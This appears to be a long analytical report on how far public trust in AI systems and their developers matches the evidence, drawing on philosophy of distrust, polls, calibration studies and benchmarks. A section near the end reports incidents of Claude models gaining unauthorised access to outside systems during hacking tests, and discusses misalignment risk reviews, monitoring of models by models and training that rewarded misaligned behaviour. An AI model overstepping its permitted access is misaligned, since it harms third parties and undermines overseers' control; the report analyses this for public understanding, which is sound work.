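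This is good evidence that distrust can protect people who have little power. It is weaker evidence for distrust as a default, because King had watched the merchants break their promise and so had specific reasons to distrust them. Krishnamurthy also accepts that distrust isn't always valuable, since it doesn't always lead to action and, combined with frustration and cynicism, may lead to extremism or violence.

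Matthes (2015), in *On the Democratic Value of Distrust*, worries that distrust of Krishnamurthy's kind may lead to apathy, since a person can be sure an institution is unjust and still rely on it. He prefers an account in which distrusting someone includes deciding not to rely on them. He also thinks a healthy distrust of elected representatives is part of democracy, whether or not it prevents an abuse in a particular case. But many non-users have no choice about relying on AI. Apathy is a real danger unless they can express their distrust in some other way, such as a vote or a lawsuit.

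Groups that earlier technologies harmed have a further reason for caution. *Distrust, Privilege, and the Quest for Invulnerability* (Blog of the APA, 2023) defends distrust "from the bottom" as a justified reaction to a community's history of subjugation, and contrasts it with distrust "from the top", which protects the position of the powerful. Such a history can affect both p and L in the threshold. If past systems worked worse for a group, its members have some reason to expect a lower p for themselves than the published average. They may also have a higher L, because someone without savings or a lawyer loses more from a wrongful rejection. The history is stronger evidence about a new system if similar institutions, with similar incentives, are building and using it.

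### How distrust feeds itself

Even warranted distrust has drawbacks. *Skepticism*, a 2023 essay in the Journal of the American Philosophical Association, notes that distrust may be both necessary and harmful for people who live under oppression. D'Cruz's *Trust and Distrust* explains several of the ways distrust does damage.

Distrust can be self-fulfilling, because people who find that nothing they do will earn them trust have less incentive to be trustworthy and fewer chances to show that they are. It can also become immune to evidence, because a distrustful person tends to interpret even good behaviour as a trick. It spreads easily from one offender to a whole group. D'Cruz adds that distrust wrongs people who are trustworthy. He cites the philosopher Laurence Thomas, who described looking over his shoulder for the danger a white passer-by had reacted to, then realising that the passer-by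 had reacted to him.

D'Cruz is writing about people. This moral objection is much weaker when the object of distrust is an AI company, and the software itself presumably can't be insulted. Thomas was entitled to have strangers regard him as a decent person, but a company that wants to put its taxis on public streets has no comparable claim to the benefit of the doubt and can reasonably be expected to provide evidence.

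The other objections apply to AI with little change. If people treat every good test result as a sign of a cover-up, their trust can't rise when systems improve, so it has no resolution. If one scandal makes them distrust all AI, they will reject good systems along with bad ones. A developer that expects the public to distrust it whatever it does has less reason to spend money on safety.

D'Cruz's answer relies on the difference between distrusting someone and merely not trusting them. A person with no evidence either way can wait and see. She can also entrust the other party with something of value despite her doubts, which gives them a chance to prove themselves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy likewise allows that the value that will come of trust sometimes justifies it. A city might extend such trust by allowing a few taxis in one district for six months.

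But D'Cruz himself raises a difficulty for this approach when he discusses Gandhi, who thought brave people should disdain distrust. He asks what right anyone has to be brave on behalf of people in a more precarious position. A council that runs a trial to give a developer a chance is being brave on behalf of the pedestrians whose safety it risks. That seems acceptable if the possible losses are small and reversible, or if the people exposed to them have agreed.

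A citizen who knows little about a system should therefore usually withhold trust without actively distrusting it, and should ask for stronger evidence the more she stands to lose and the less she stands to gain. This doesn't settle what should count as evidence for someone who can't examine the system herself.

### Raising trust and deserving it

Companies and governments often say they want the public to trust AI more. They can achieve this without making AI more trustworthy. *A perceptional view of the Coleman model of trust* shows how people who recruit for network marketing schemes use stories to change what recruits expect to gain and lose. For example, having to recruit friends and family comes to look like a benefit. Joining then seems rational, although the scheme is no better than before.

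Manzini and colleagues cite evidence that human-like behaviour in a machine may make up for low reliability in people's eyes. They also observe that some research on trust in AI assumes more trust is desirable because it encourages adoption, and they worry that developers could use its findings to induce trust in systems that don't deserve it. In her Tanner Lectures, the philosopher Annette Baier says a climate of trust can hide exploitation for long periods because the exploitation is "bland and friendly". She thinks this partly justifies the suspicion many decent people feel towards attempts to restore trust.

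A developer that wants more acceptance could instead compensate the people it puts at risk or share its profits with them. This would change L or B and give people a better reason to accept the system. But it would raise p, and so make the developer deserve more trust, only if having to pay for failures made the developer more careful and failures less likely.

People don't always trust what deserves trust. According to an essay in The Philosopher, the philosopher Onora O'Neill, who has written widely on trust, says too little about what to do when this happens. If people underestimate a good system, it is legitimate to try to raise their trust, as long as it rises because they have seen evidence that the system is good.

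Good behaviour is ambiguous evidence if its purpose is to win people over. During the first weeks of the Birmingham campaign, the police commissioner, Bull Connor, treated the demonstrators with some restraint. Krishnamurthy explains that King did not trust him because he thought Connor was holding back only to defeat the protests. On 3 May 1963, the day after hundreds of children marched, Connor turned high-pressure hoses on the students who came back. A developer that behaves well mainly to be trusted may also stop once good behaviour no longer benefits it.

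## What do non-users and the wider public believe about AI?

More Americans view AI negatively than positively, even in surveys that ask about it in quite different ways. In *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, Roser (2026) compared five recent surveys of US adults for the statistics site Our World in Data.

| Pollster | Dates in 2026 | Adults | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
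| Pew Research Center | 22–28 June | 3,488 | 52% more concerned than excited, 37% equally both, 9% more excited |
| Gallup and Bentley University | 4–11 May | 3,270 | 9% positive, with a middle option on offer |
| Quinnipiac University | 19–23 March | 1,397 | 55% expect more harm, 34% more good |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | 16 June–19 July | 1,320 | More negative than positive |
| Ipsos | 9–13 October | 2,545 | 17% "extremely bad" for society, 2% "extremely good" |

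Pew asked people how the increased use of AI in daily life makes them feel. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reports that the share who were concerned rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023 and has stayed within two points of that since. The share was 37% in 2021, but that figure is only roughly comparable because Pew worded the question slightly differently that year. In an October 2026 AP-NORC poll, 64% of Americans said AI is developing too fast, according to Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026).

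### What the wording changes

Pew and Quinnipiac found similar negative shares (52% and 55%) but very different positive ones (9% and 34%). Much of the difference is probably because Pew let people say they were equally concerned and excited, while Quinnipiac's figures leave only 11% who chose neither harm nor good. Many people with mixed feelings seem to choose the positive answer when they have to pick a side. However, the two polls aren't directly comparable, since Pew asked about feelings and Quinnipiac asked about effects.

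The middle option in Pew's survey doesn't account for concern outweighing excitement. Even if all of the 37% who chose it had chosen excitement instead, the excited share would have been 46%, still below the 52% who were concerned. But the middle option does affect how lopsided opinion looks. Negative answers outnumber positive ones by more than five to one in Pew's survey and by about 1.6 to one in Quinnipiac's.

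Poll results also depend on how pollsters find people. Roser included only polls with probability samples, in which the pollster selects people at random. Quinnipiac dialled random telephone numbers, and the other four pollsters used online panels recruited at random, mostly by post. Anyone can sign up to an opt-in panel, and those who do may be unusual or may not answer seriously. Roser cites an opt-in poll in which 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. When Pew put the same question to its randomly recruited panel, 3% agreed.

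A bigger problem for this report is that none of these headline questions measures trust. A woman who expects AI to become good enough to take her job may be more concerned than excited because her competence trust in it is high. Her case is plausible, since McClain and Park report that 71% of Americans expect AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024.

How concerned people are about a risk doesn't show how likely they think it is. In a Quinnipiac poll in September 2026, 38% were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Roser infers from this that 73% believe there is such a risk. That's probably right, but someone who puts the risk at one in a thousand could reasonably be very concerned about it.

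### People who don't use AI, and AI they didn't choose

About half of US adults (51%) never use chatbots, according to a Pew survey of 5,119 people in February 2026 (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026, *Why don't people use chatbots?*). The share is 77% among people aged 65 and over and 34% among those under 30. Two-thirds of non-users think they are unlikely to start within a year.

The share of Americans who use chatbots rose from 33% to 49% in two years, according to Tech Newsday's *Americans are using AI chatbots more than ever, but most remain skeptical* (2026). Pew Research Center (2026) notes that it used to ask whether people had ever used a chatbot and has since changed the question. The real increase may be larger, because someone who tried ChatGPT once and gave up counted as a user under the old wording but might not under the new one.

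Many people who never use chatbots still read AI-generated text. *AI Chatbot Use Hits 49%, But Skepticism Stays High* (Southern, 2026) reports that 60% of US adults read the AI summaries in search results. Since 51% never use a chatbot, at least 11% of adults must read these summaries without using chatbots.

The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and News Report 2026* (2026) covers this kind of exposure in the United States, Argentina, Japan, Australia, Britain, France, Denmark, Norway and Finland. Simon (2026), a co-author of the report, writes in *AI is becoming an information gateway* that 57% of people had seen AI-generated answers or summaries in search in the past week. A third-party summary, fg-zettelkasten's *Generative AI and News Report 2026* (2026), adds that 25% had seen AI summaries on their devices, 21% had seen them on social media or messaging apps, and 49% had come across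 an AI feature on a news site or app.

YouGov surveyed about 2,000 people in each country for the institute in August and September 2026. It filled quotas for characteristics such as age, region and education rather than drawing a random sample, so some of the doubts about opt-in panels apply. Simon reports that 49% of Americans in this survey use AI weekly, the same share that told Pew in February that they use chatbots at all. Use may have grown in those six months, and the two questions differ, but people who join online panels may also be keener on technology than other people.

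The institute found a wide gap in optimism between heavy AI users and people who never use it. *AI information gateway use grows, but audiences still reject AI-made news* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) relays Simon's worry that public institutions will increasingly make decisions about AI that affect people whether or not they use it. Weekly use is higher in professional occupations. If the officials who buy AI systems are mostly enthusiastic users, they may not anticipate how the people those systems affect will feel.

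Even heavy ChatGPT users are non-users of the software that employers run on job applications. Asking people about AI in hospitals or newsrooms is therefore a better way to learn about non-users' trust than comparing chatbot users with everyone else.

### Trust in AI systems

Pollsters mostly measure trust in AI systems' competence by asking users about accuracy. Simon reports that across the nine countries, most people who turned to AI for facts (75%), advice (76%) or news (72%) trusted its answers. Only 21% said they use AI because it is more reliable than other sources, while 64% cited faster or easier answers.

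The figure was much lower in another survey from the same institute, the Digital News Report 2026, in which 44% of active users trusted AI-generated news, according to The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low*. The countries and questions differed, but part of the gap may be because people think better of the answers they got than of AI news in general.

Gottfried and colleagues found that 76% of Americans who never use chatbots gave distrust of their accuracy as a reason for not using them, and 45% called it a major reason. More (79%) were concerned about how their personal information would be used. This concern is closer to alignment trust in the developer, because a company could misuse personal data even if its chatbot never made a mistake.

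When pollsters ask about AI systems that other people operate, they usually ask how comfortable respondents are with them. *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, 2026) found that 60% of US adults are uncomfortable with AI being used in tasks such as diagnosis and treatment, while 30% are comfortable. People were most open to AI translating for patients and least open to it deciding on health insurance claims.

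So the public distinguishes between tasks, which suggests some resolution. The order also makes sense in terms of alignment, since a patient and a hospital both want an accurate translation, while an insurer can save money by turning down a valid claim. But people may also have been thinking about the stakes or difficulty of the tasks, and we can't separate these explanations using a question about comfort. Someone may also be uncomfortable with a system without misjudging how well it works, like the neighbour who refused the driverless taxis.

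People were also less comfortable with news when AI made more of it. Across the nine countries, 67% were comfortable with news made by humans, 19% with news made mostly by AI with some human oversight, and 12% with news made entirely by AI.

### Trust in the organisations behind AI

In February, Pew asked Americans how much confidence they have in US companies to develop and use AI "responsibly" and in the government to regulate it "effectively" (Pew Research Center, *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP*, 2026). *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that 59% distrust the companies and 67% distrust the government. "Distrust" is a bit strong, since the figures include people with "not too much" confidence as well as those with none. The two figures add up to 126%, so at least 26% of adults have little or no confidence in either.

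"Responsibly" mainly concerns alignment trust and "effectively" mainly concerns competence, but the two overlap, since a company that doesn't know how to test its models isn't acting responsibly. Someone who doubts both has little of what Manzini and colleagues call confidence. She doesn't expect the developer to have good motives or the rules around it to offer much protection.

In *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies*, Hale (2026) reports that three in five Britons are not fans of the big AI companies. Euronews' *AI has failed to win people's trust. Its makers?* (2026) describes surveys in Europe and the US in which people distrust both the technology and the executives promoting it.

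The Reuters Institute's results are harder to reconcile with this. According to fg-zettelkasten, people in the nine countries were optimistic about how scientists, healthcare and AI companies will use AI, and pessimistic about governments, politicians, social media and news media. People may expect AI companies to be good at using their own technology without trusting their motives. Similarly, people can expect AI to benefit medicine overall and still not want it to diagnose them.

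The institute also asked about ability, benevolence and integrity, three qualities that researchers often treat as the basis of trust. Ability corresponds to competence trust, and the other two roughly to alignment trust. Perceived dishonesty drove the pessimism. People who think politicians are dishonest presumably expect them to use AI dishonestly too, and a more accurate model wouldn't reassure them.

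This is the survey's most useful finding for understanding non-users, because it concerns the organisations that use AI on or around other people. The four cells cover only the system and its developer. We can infer little about whether an applicant trusts an employer with a screening tool from her opinion of Anthropic or OpenAI.

### Countries and parties

In September 2026, Gallup and Pew each published results from 37 countries within a week of each other. Gallup's *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026) reports that optimism about AI outweighs concern, though people in Western countries are very worried. Pew's *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026) reports that people are pessimistic about jobs and economic inequality. These conclusions seem opposed but can both be true, since someone can welcome AI overall and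 still expect it to cause job losses.

Some people hold mixed views of AI. In the international polling in Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026), 59% said that products using AI have more benefits than drawbacks and 52% said such products make them nervous, so some must have said both. Agreement with favourable statements was very high in Indonesia and China. Japan had some of the lowest agreement rates across statements about nervousness, trust, excitement and other attitudes. This may be partly because Japanese respondents are reluctant to agree with survey statements of any kind, which would make Japan look more distrustful than it is.

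People in richer countries are generally more pessimistic about AI. In a poll that GZERO Media (2026) described in June, the United States and Canada had the most negative views of AI's effect on society, followed by France, the United Kingdom and Germany. Nigeria had the most positive, followed by Vietnam, India and Brazil. These results don't show whose views are better calibrated, because the systems, the laws and the jobs at risk differ between these countries. The question may also mean different things in different places. In *How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI*, Lau and Nugroho point out that awareness and use vary so much that a question people find easy in one country may confuse people in another.

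Rankings of trust in government to regulate AI are especially unreliable. Ground News' *Why Opinion on AI Is so Divided* quotes a report on the AI Index that puts the US last among the countries surveyed. In Pew Research Center's 2025 survey of 25 countries, however, only 22% of Greeks trusted their country to regulate AI effectively, compared with 44% of Americans (47% of Americans did not). American opinion may have worsened by February 2026, when 67% had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI. But the 2025 question was about "their country" and the 2026 question about "the U.S. government", and many Americans would answer those differently on any subject.

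Americans' views of AI have started to divide by party. Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* reports that in June 2025, 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI. A year later, the figures were 49% of Republicans and 56% of Democrats, according to Roser's account of Pew's September 2026 analysis. The parties differed more on regulation in the 2025 survey, in which 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats trusted the US to regulate AI effectively.

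Views of AI companies have also become partisan. The Washington Times (2026), citing the Axios Harris Poll, reports that Democrats and Republicans viewed them similarly in 2024, but that Democrats now have almost no favourable view of them. The same article notes that the new administration has focused on deregulation and reversed earlier oversight. Democrats might have reacted to a real change in how much protection they can expect or taken their cue from the party in power, but we can't tell which from these polls.

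### Does using AI make people trust it?

People who use AI a lot are more optimistic about it, as are people who use technology a lot in general. Pew Research Center (2025) found that 52% of Greeks who go online less often were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 20% of those who are online almost constantly. This pattern does not by itself show that non-users would trust AI more if they tried it.

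Users may trust AI more than non-users because people who already trust it are more likely to choose to use it. Suppose that 50 of 100 people trust AI and 50 don't, and that 40 of the first group and 10 of the second start using it. Then 80% of users trust AI and only 20% of non-users do, although using it has changed nobody's mind. Now suppose that employers make another 20 of the distrustful people use it. Trust falls to 57% among users (40 of 70) and rises to 33% among non-users (10 of 30), again without anyone changing their mind. So neither a gap between the groups nor a change in that gap shows how using AI affects trust.

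Three-quarters of American non-users say distrust of AI's accuracy is a reason they don't use it, which is decent evidence that choice explains at least part of the gap. Even more cited lack of interest, and people can be wrong about their own reasons, but distrust probably has some effect. Distrust doesn't stop everyone from using AI, though. YouGov's *Britons are concerned about AI* reports that half of Britons use it every week despite their concerns about privacy and trust.

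The evidence that use makes people like AI more is weaker. Chatbot use in the US rose by about half between 2024 and 2026, yet the share of people concerned about AI hardly changed (51% and 52%). Among adults under 30, who are the most likely to use chatbots, that share rose from 39% to 55% over the same period. If use had a large positive effect on general attitudes, we would expect this group to have become less worried. Use may have reassured them a little, but fear for their jobs may have outweighed that effect. Pew surveyed different samples each year, so the figures don't show whether the people who started using chatbots are the ones who became more concerned.

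Better evidence would come from following the same people over time, or from giving a randomly chosen half of a group of non-users access to a chatbot and comparing the two halves later. The review mentioned in the first section found that trust in virtual AI tended to fall with use, which is some reason to doubt that more use always means more trust. However, people who agree to try a system in a laboratory probably differ from 70-year-olds with no interest in chatbots.

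Even if using AI raises trust, the added trust might not be better calibrated. Someone who uses a chatbot for a month learns how well it answers her questions, but almost nothing about whether a hospital's AI misses tumours on scans or an insurer's software rejects valid claims. If the experience made her trust those systems more, her trust would have poor functional specificity.

### What pollsters hardly ask

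Of the four cells, surveys cover alignment trust in developers and users' competence trust in chatbots fairly well, but they hardly cover competence trust in developers. Pollsters ask whether AI companies are responsible, but rarely whether people think these companies understand their own models or could contain a dangerous one. YouGov's *How trustworthy, in general, do you rate the leaders* (2026) uses its title as the survey question, which doesn't separate sincerity from competence. Someone who thinks an executive is sincere but not competent has no good way to answer it.

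Alignment trust in systems also gets little attention separately from comfort. A question with a checkable answer would be more useful, such as "Of every 100 qualified people with a gap in their employment history, how many would a screening tool mark down because of it?"

Simon notes that many people have no clear or strong view on whether AI output is trustworthy, and large shares of Americans told Pew they were unsure how AI would affect healthcare. "Not sure" is probably the best-calibrated answer for someone who has seen no evidence about a system. Pollsters should offer that option, because someone who is unsure but has to choose between trust and distrust will give an opinion she doesn't hold.

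## How well do public beliefs match the evidence?

To judge whether the public trusts AI too much or too little, we need to compare what people believe with how AI systems and their developers perform. The comparison is rough because pollsters and testers seldom measure the same thing. It is easiest for competence, because researchers can ask a chatbot questions with known answers and count how many it gets right.

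### What people think language models know

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) made this comparison for language models, the systems behind chatbots. The researchers recruited 301 people in the United States through an online platform and gave each person 40 questions with a model's answers and explanations. Some participants saw multiple-choice questions, from high-school to professional level, answered by GPT-3.5 or PaLM2. Others saw trivia questions answered by a version of GPT-4o. Participants estimated the probability that each answer was correct. The researchers also extracted the probability that the model assigned to its answer, which participants never saw.

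To measure calibration, the researchers grouped the answers by how confident participants were, then compared the average confidence in each group with the share of correct answers. Suppose people give 60 answers a 90% chance of being right and 40 answers a 50% chance. If 60% of the first group and 45% of the second are right, the gaps are 30 and 5 points, and the calibration error is their weighted average, 20 points. For all three models, this error was much larger for participants than for the models' own probabilities. On the multiple-choice questions, this was mainly because participants overestimated the models.

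Participants' resolution was also poor. Steyvers and colleagues calculated how often a randomly chosen correct answer got a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would score 0.50. The models' own probabilities scored between 0.75 and 0.78, while participants scored between 0.59 and 0.60. The models' probabilities therefore contained useful information about which answers were doubtful that their explanations didn't convey.

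Longer explanations made participants more confident without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. Participants' calibration and resolution both improved in a simulation of a model that expressed doubt only when its own probability was low. But this works only if the model's own confidence is well calibrated. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that the commercially available models it tested were overconfident on average, especially on hard tasks, and underconfident on the easiest ones.

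Overestimating the models didn't necessarily lead participants to worse choices. On the multiple-choice questions, they gave their own answers after seeing the model's, and they chose the same answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. Accepting the model's answer was therefore sensible for people who knew little about the subject. Better calibration would have helped them mainly by showing them when to look for a better source.

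UC Irvine (2025), Steyvers's university, overgeneralized slightly when it announced that people "generally overestimate" the accuracy of language models. The study deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure, and GPT-3.5 got only 55% of its questions right, so anyone who expected its usual accuracy would have overestimated it. The choice of questions doesn't explain the poor resolution, though, because a wide range of difficulty should have made good and bad answers easier to tell apart.

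The models are also old, but the participants read answers to questions they hadn't asked, much as non-users now read AI summaries at the top of their search results. Three-quarters of Americans who never use chatbots say they distrust AI's accuracy, but they may still believe a fluent summary when they read one.

### Why one level of trust in "AI" can't fit

Even a well-informed reader of that summary would need to know which model wrote it. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, asks them difficult factual questions in fields such as health, law and business, and measures how often they guess when they don't know the answer. Its *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines this "hallucination rate" as the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model doesn't answer correctly. The rest are partial answers and questions the model declines to answer.

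Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reports that in autumn 2026 this guessing rate was 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 50% for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports a rate of 59% for the newer GPT-6.2 Astra.

A model that guesses a lot may still be more useful, because it may also answer more questions correctly. The company publishes a net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, which allows a fuller comparison. The table combines these scores with the accuracy figures and guessing rates. Some entries are calculated from these figures, and all are rounded.

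| Model | Right | Wrong | Partial or no answer | Guessing rate | Right when it answers fully |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Gemini 4 Argon** | 48% | 2% | 50% | 4% | 96% |
| **Claude Opus 5.5** | 65% | 17% | 17% | 50% | 79% |
| **Claude Fable 5.2** | 79% | 12% | 9% | 57% | 87% |

Someone who gave every full answer an 87% chance of being right would match the average accuracy of the three models, but would undertrust Argon by 9 points and overtrust Opus by 8. These errors nearly cancel out, as did those of the members of Society A.

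The best model also depends on the stakes. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right answer does good, Fable is best. If a wrong answer does more than about three times as much harm as a right answer does good, Argon is better because it often declines to answer. A patient reading about drug doses should probably prefer Argon, and someone settling a bet should prefer Fable.

A model's performance also varies with its settings and the task. Gemini 4 Carbon's guessing rate was 4% at medium effort but 11% at high effort. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, Lee found that the model set a record in mathematics but trailed an Anthropic model in software engineering. Cheap models can be far weaker than these. Meta's low-cost Muse Ember scores 36 on Artificial Analysis's general index, while Gemini 4 Carbon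 scores 60. A free service that millions of people see may well run on a cheap model, so the public could underestimate the best AI systems while overestimating the ones they actually encounter.

Beliefs about competence also go out of date quickly. In November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that even the best models gave only slightly more right answers than wrong ones on its factual test. About a year later, Fable's net score was 67, although Artificial Analysis had removed questions that had become too easy. Someone who concluded from trying a chatbot in 2025 that it made things up half the time may have been right about hard questions then, but would be badly wrong about Fable.

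Pollsters seldom ask about specific abilities, so it is hard to say how far public beliefs lag behind what AI can do. In a test called MirrorCode, AI agents recreate complex programs without seeing the original code. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reports that agents can complete tasks of this kind that would take people weeks. A poll could describe such a task and ask whether AI can do it. I can only guess, but I expect most people who never use chatbots would say no.

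### Aligned systems or limited ones?

No comparable test exists for alignment. Cotra (2026) notes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that researchers have no agreed way to measure whether a powerful AI system would try to escape human control. Developers publish scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training just taught the models to do well on those tests.

The nearest substitute is an outside review of a developer's own assessment. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) concluded that there was a low risk of its models causing catastrophic harm through having different aims from the people in charge. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes examined that argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026). Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities,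 not because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

Calibrated trust depends on distinguishing an AI that can't cause a catastrophe from one that wouldn't even if it could. METR's review gives the public a reason to expect no catastrophe from the models it covers. But that reason rests on what the models are unable to do, so it gives much less reason to trust their alignment, and it would weaken if models became more capable.

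Anthropic's own argument has a similar weakness because it depends heavily on its models not having a severe hidden misalignment that affects all their behaviour. Anthropic considers such a misalignment very unlikely, but thinks that if it existed, the company's safeguards would be only "somewhat likely" to prevent catastrophic harm.

The reassurance from limited capabilities may not last long either. In November, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that the abilities models need for AI research are also getting harder to measure. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary, notes that Anthropic had already raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" between its first and second reports.

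Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four real incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during hacking tests. Claude had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that a first scan had flagged. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

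Most of the transcripts probably gave the model no opportunity for such a break-in, so finding only four cases among so many is less reassuring than it may sound. The model may also have believed that nothing real was at stake in those four incidents, which makes them ambiguous evidence about its aims. Anthropic also relied partly on Claude to check Claude. The search found all four known incidents, which is some evidence that it works, but it might still miss a kind of misbehaviour that nobody has thought to look for.

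This evidence concerns catastrophes, so it is of little use to the job applicant, who wants to know whether a screening tool will mark her down for a gap in her employment history. A system that poses no threat to humanity could still be poorly aligned with her interests. Answering her question would require error rates for applicants like her, and vendors and employers hold most of the data.

### Do developers deserve the public's distrust?

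The companies that build the best models are clearly good at making AI more capable, but less good at keeping it under control. According to the security blogger's commentary, Anthropic went eleven months without noticing a gap in one of its safeguards against chemical and biological misuse. Its first search for the hacking incidents also missed the transcripts containing the fourth. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi lists further lapses, including unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources and training that directly rewarded misaligned behaviour.

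We know about these lapses largely because Anthropic disclosed them in a 186-page report. A developer that published nothing would have fewer known mistakes. People who judge companies by counting known mistakes would therefore tend to trust the secretive ones most, and could end up trusting less trustworthy companies more than trustworthy ones.

Outside reviews are a better guide. In May 2026, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report didn't adequately support the company's claim that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research was very low. Six months later, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk from the July models had been low. But METR thought it plausible that these models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold, which casts doubt on Anthropic's judgement of how close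 the danger was.

The public's low alignment trust in developers can be compared with independent ratings. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that has called for a pause in the development of powerful AI, asks outside experts to grade companies' safety practices. In its July 2025 index, Anthropic received the highest grade, a C+. OpenAI received a C, Google DeepMind a C−, and xAI and Meta Ds, and the Chinese developers Zhipu and DeepSeek failed. No company scored above a D for its plans to prevent an existential catastrophe.

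These grades are more than a year old, and an organisation with different priorities might have given higher ones. They also combine alignment with competence, since a company may have weak safety plans because it doesn't care or because nobody knows how to write better ones. Still, they give little support to the view that the 59% of Americans with little or no confidence in companies to develop AI responsibly are being unfair.

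AI companies have a mixed record on safety commitments. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured to a team working on how to control superhuman AI. It disbanded the team the following May, and people familiar with the team's work told Fortune that it never received that share. But Cotra notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing some of their training to improve safety after a wave of misalignment incidents in 2026. If the reports are accurate, the companies slowed down even though they badly want to beat their competitors, which is stronger evidence of good intentions than a promise.

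Some commitments are hard to assess because companies revise them. Since its previous risk report, Anthropic has changed its risk thresholds for the automation of AI research and the development of new biological and chemical weapons. The new thresholds may be better, but a member of the public checking whether Anthropic kept its commitments would first have to work out which version to use.

Differences between companies are probably a bigger problem for calibration than the average. If the grades are roughly right, a person should trust Anthropic noticeably more than DeepSeek on safety. Pew asked about "U.S. companies" as a group, so its results don't show whether people make such distinctions. Willingness to accept outside scrutiny may be another way to tell companies apart. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot assessment of misalignment risks inside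 companies, in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part.

### Experts as a yardstick

Where there are no tests or records to check beliefs against, a gap between expert and public opinion does not by itself show that the public is wrong. The gap is large. In surveys reproduced in Stanford HAI's *Public Opinion* (2026), 84% of AI experts expected AI to have a positive impact on medical care over the next 20 years, compared with 44% of US adults. For schools, the figures were 61% and 24%.

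The two groups also disagreed about jobs. Among the public, 64% expected AI to lead to fewer jobs overall. At most 48% of experts did, since 19% expected more jobs and 33% expected little change.

Experts in AI are not necessarily experts in hospitals, schools or labour markets, and many make their living from AI. People who think AI will do a lot of good are also more likely to choose a career in it. Even without bias, an expert who expects AI to raise average living standards might call its impact positive, while a warehouse worker who agrees with the forecast but expects to lose his job might not.

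Experts disagree too. evhub's *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), adapted from a document for colleagues at Anthropic, describes most current language models as "pretty well aligned" but expresses strong worry about future ones. According to Cotra, by September 2026 a number of researchers and industry leaders thought the risk of losing control of AI was urgent enough to justify slowing its development soon. Better access to the evidence doesn't always resolve such disagreements. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that much of the confidential evidence METR saw had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organizations were significantly uncertain about what it meant.

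Forecasts whose dates have passed directly test expertise. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament in which AI experts and "superforecasters", people with excellent records of predicting world events, estimated how fast AI would improve. They were asked how likely AI was to reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The experts estimated 8.6% and the superforecasters 2.3%. Systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached that standard in July 2025.

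One surprising event doesn't prove that these forecasts were unreasonable, since events with an 8.6% chance do happen, but both groups also underestimated progress on other AI tests in the tournament. If a member of the public had put the chance at 40%, a researcher using the experts as a yardstick in 2022 would have recorded her as overestimating AI, although her forecast was closer to the truth than theirs. The experts were still more accurate than the superforecasters, so knowledge of the field seems to have helped.

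The public's forecasts are harder to score. Pew's question about jobs, for example, covers the next 20 years, so nobody can check the answers until the 2040s. To compare how accurately the public and experts forecast, pollsters would have to ask both groups for probabilities of events a year or two away.

Experts who misjudged how fast AI would improve may still be right about its effects on medicine. Faster progress could bring the benefits they expect sooner, but it could also bring the dangers sooner and leave less time to deal with them. Expert opinion is most useful where experts can check it against results, such as how often AI misses tumours on scans. It is much less useful as a standard for how the public should feel about AI over the next two decades.

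### Where trust is too high or too low

These comparisons support few firm conclusions. People's general views of AI systems' competence differ so much from their reactions to particular answers that the two need to be judged separately.

| | Competence trust | Alignment trust |
|---|---|---|
| **In the system** | Too high for individual answers from language models; probably too low for what the best systems can do | Unknown |
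| **In the developer** | Unknown | About right on average, with unknown resolution |

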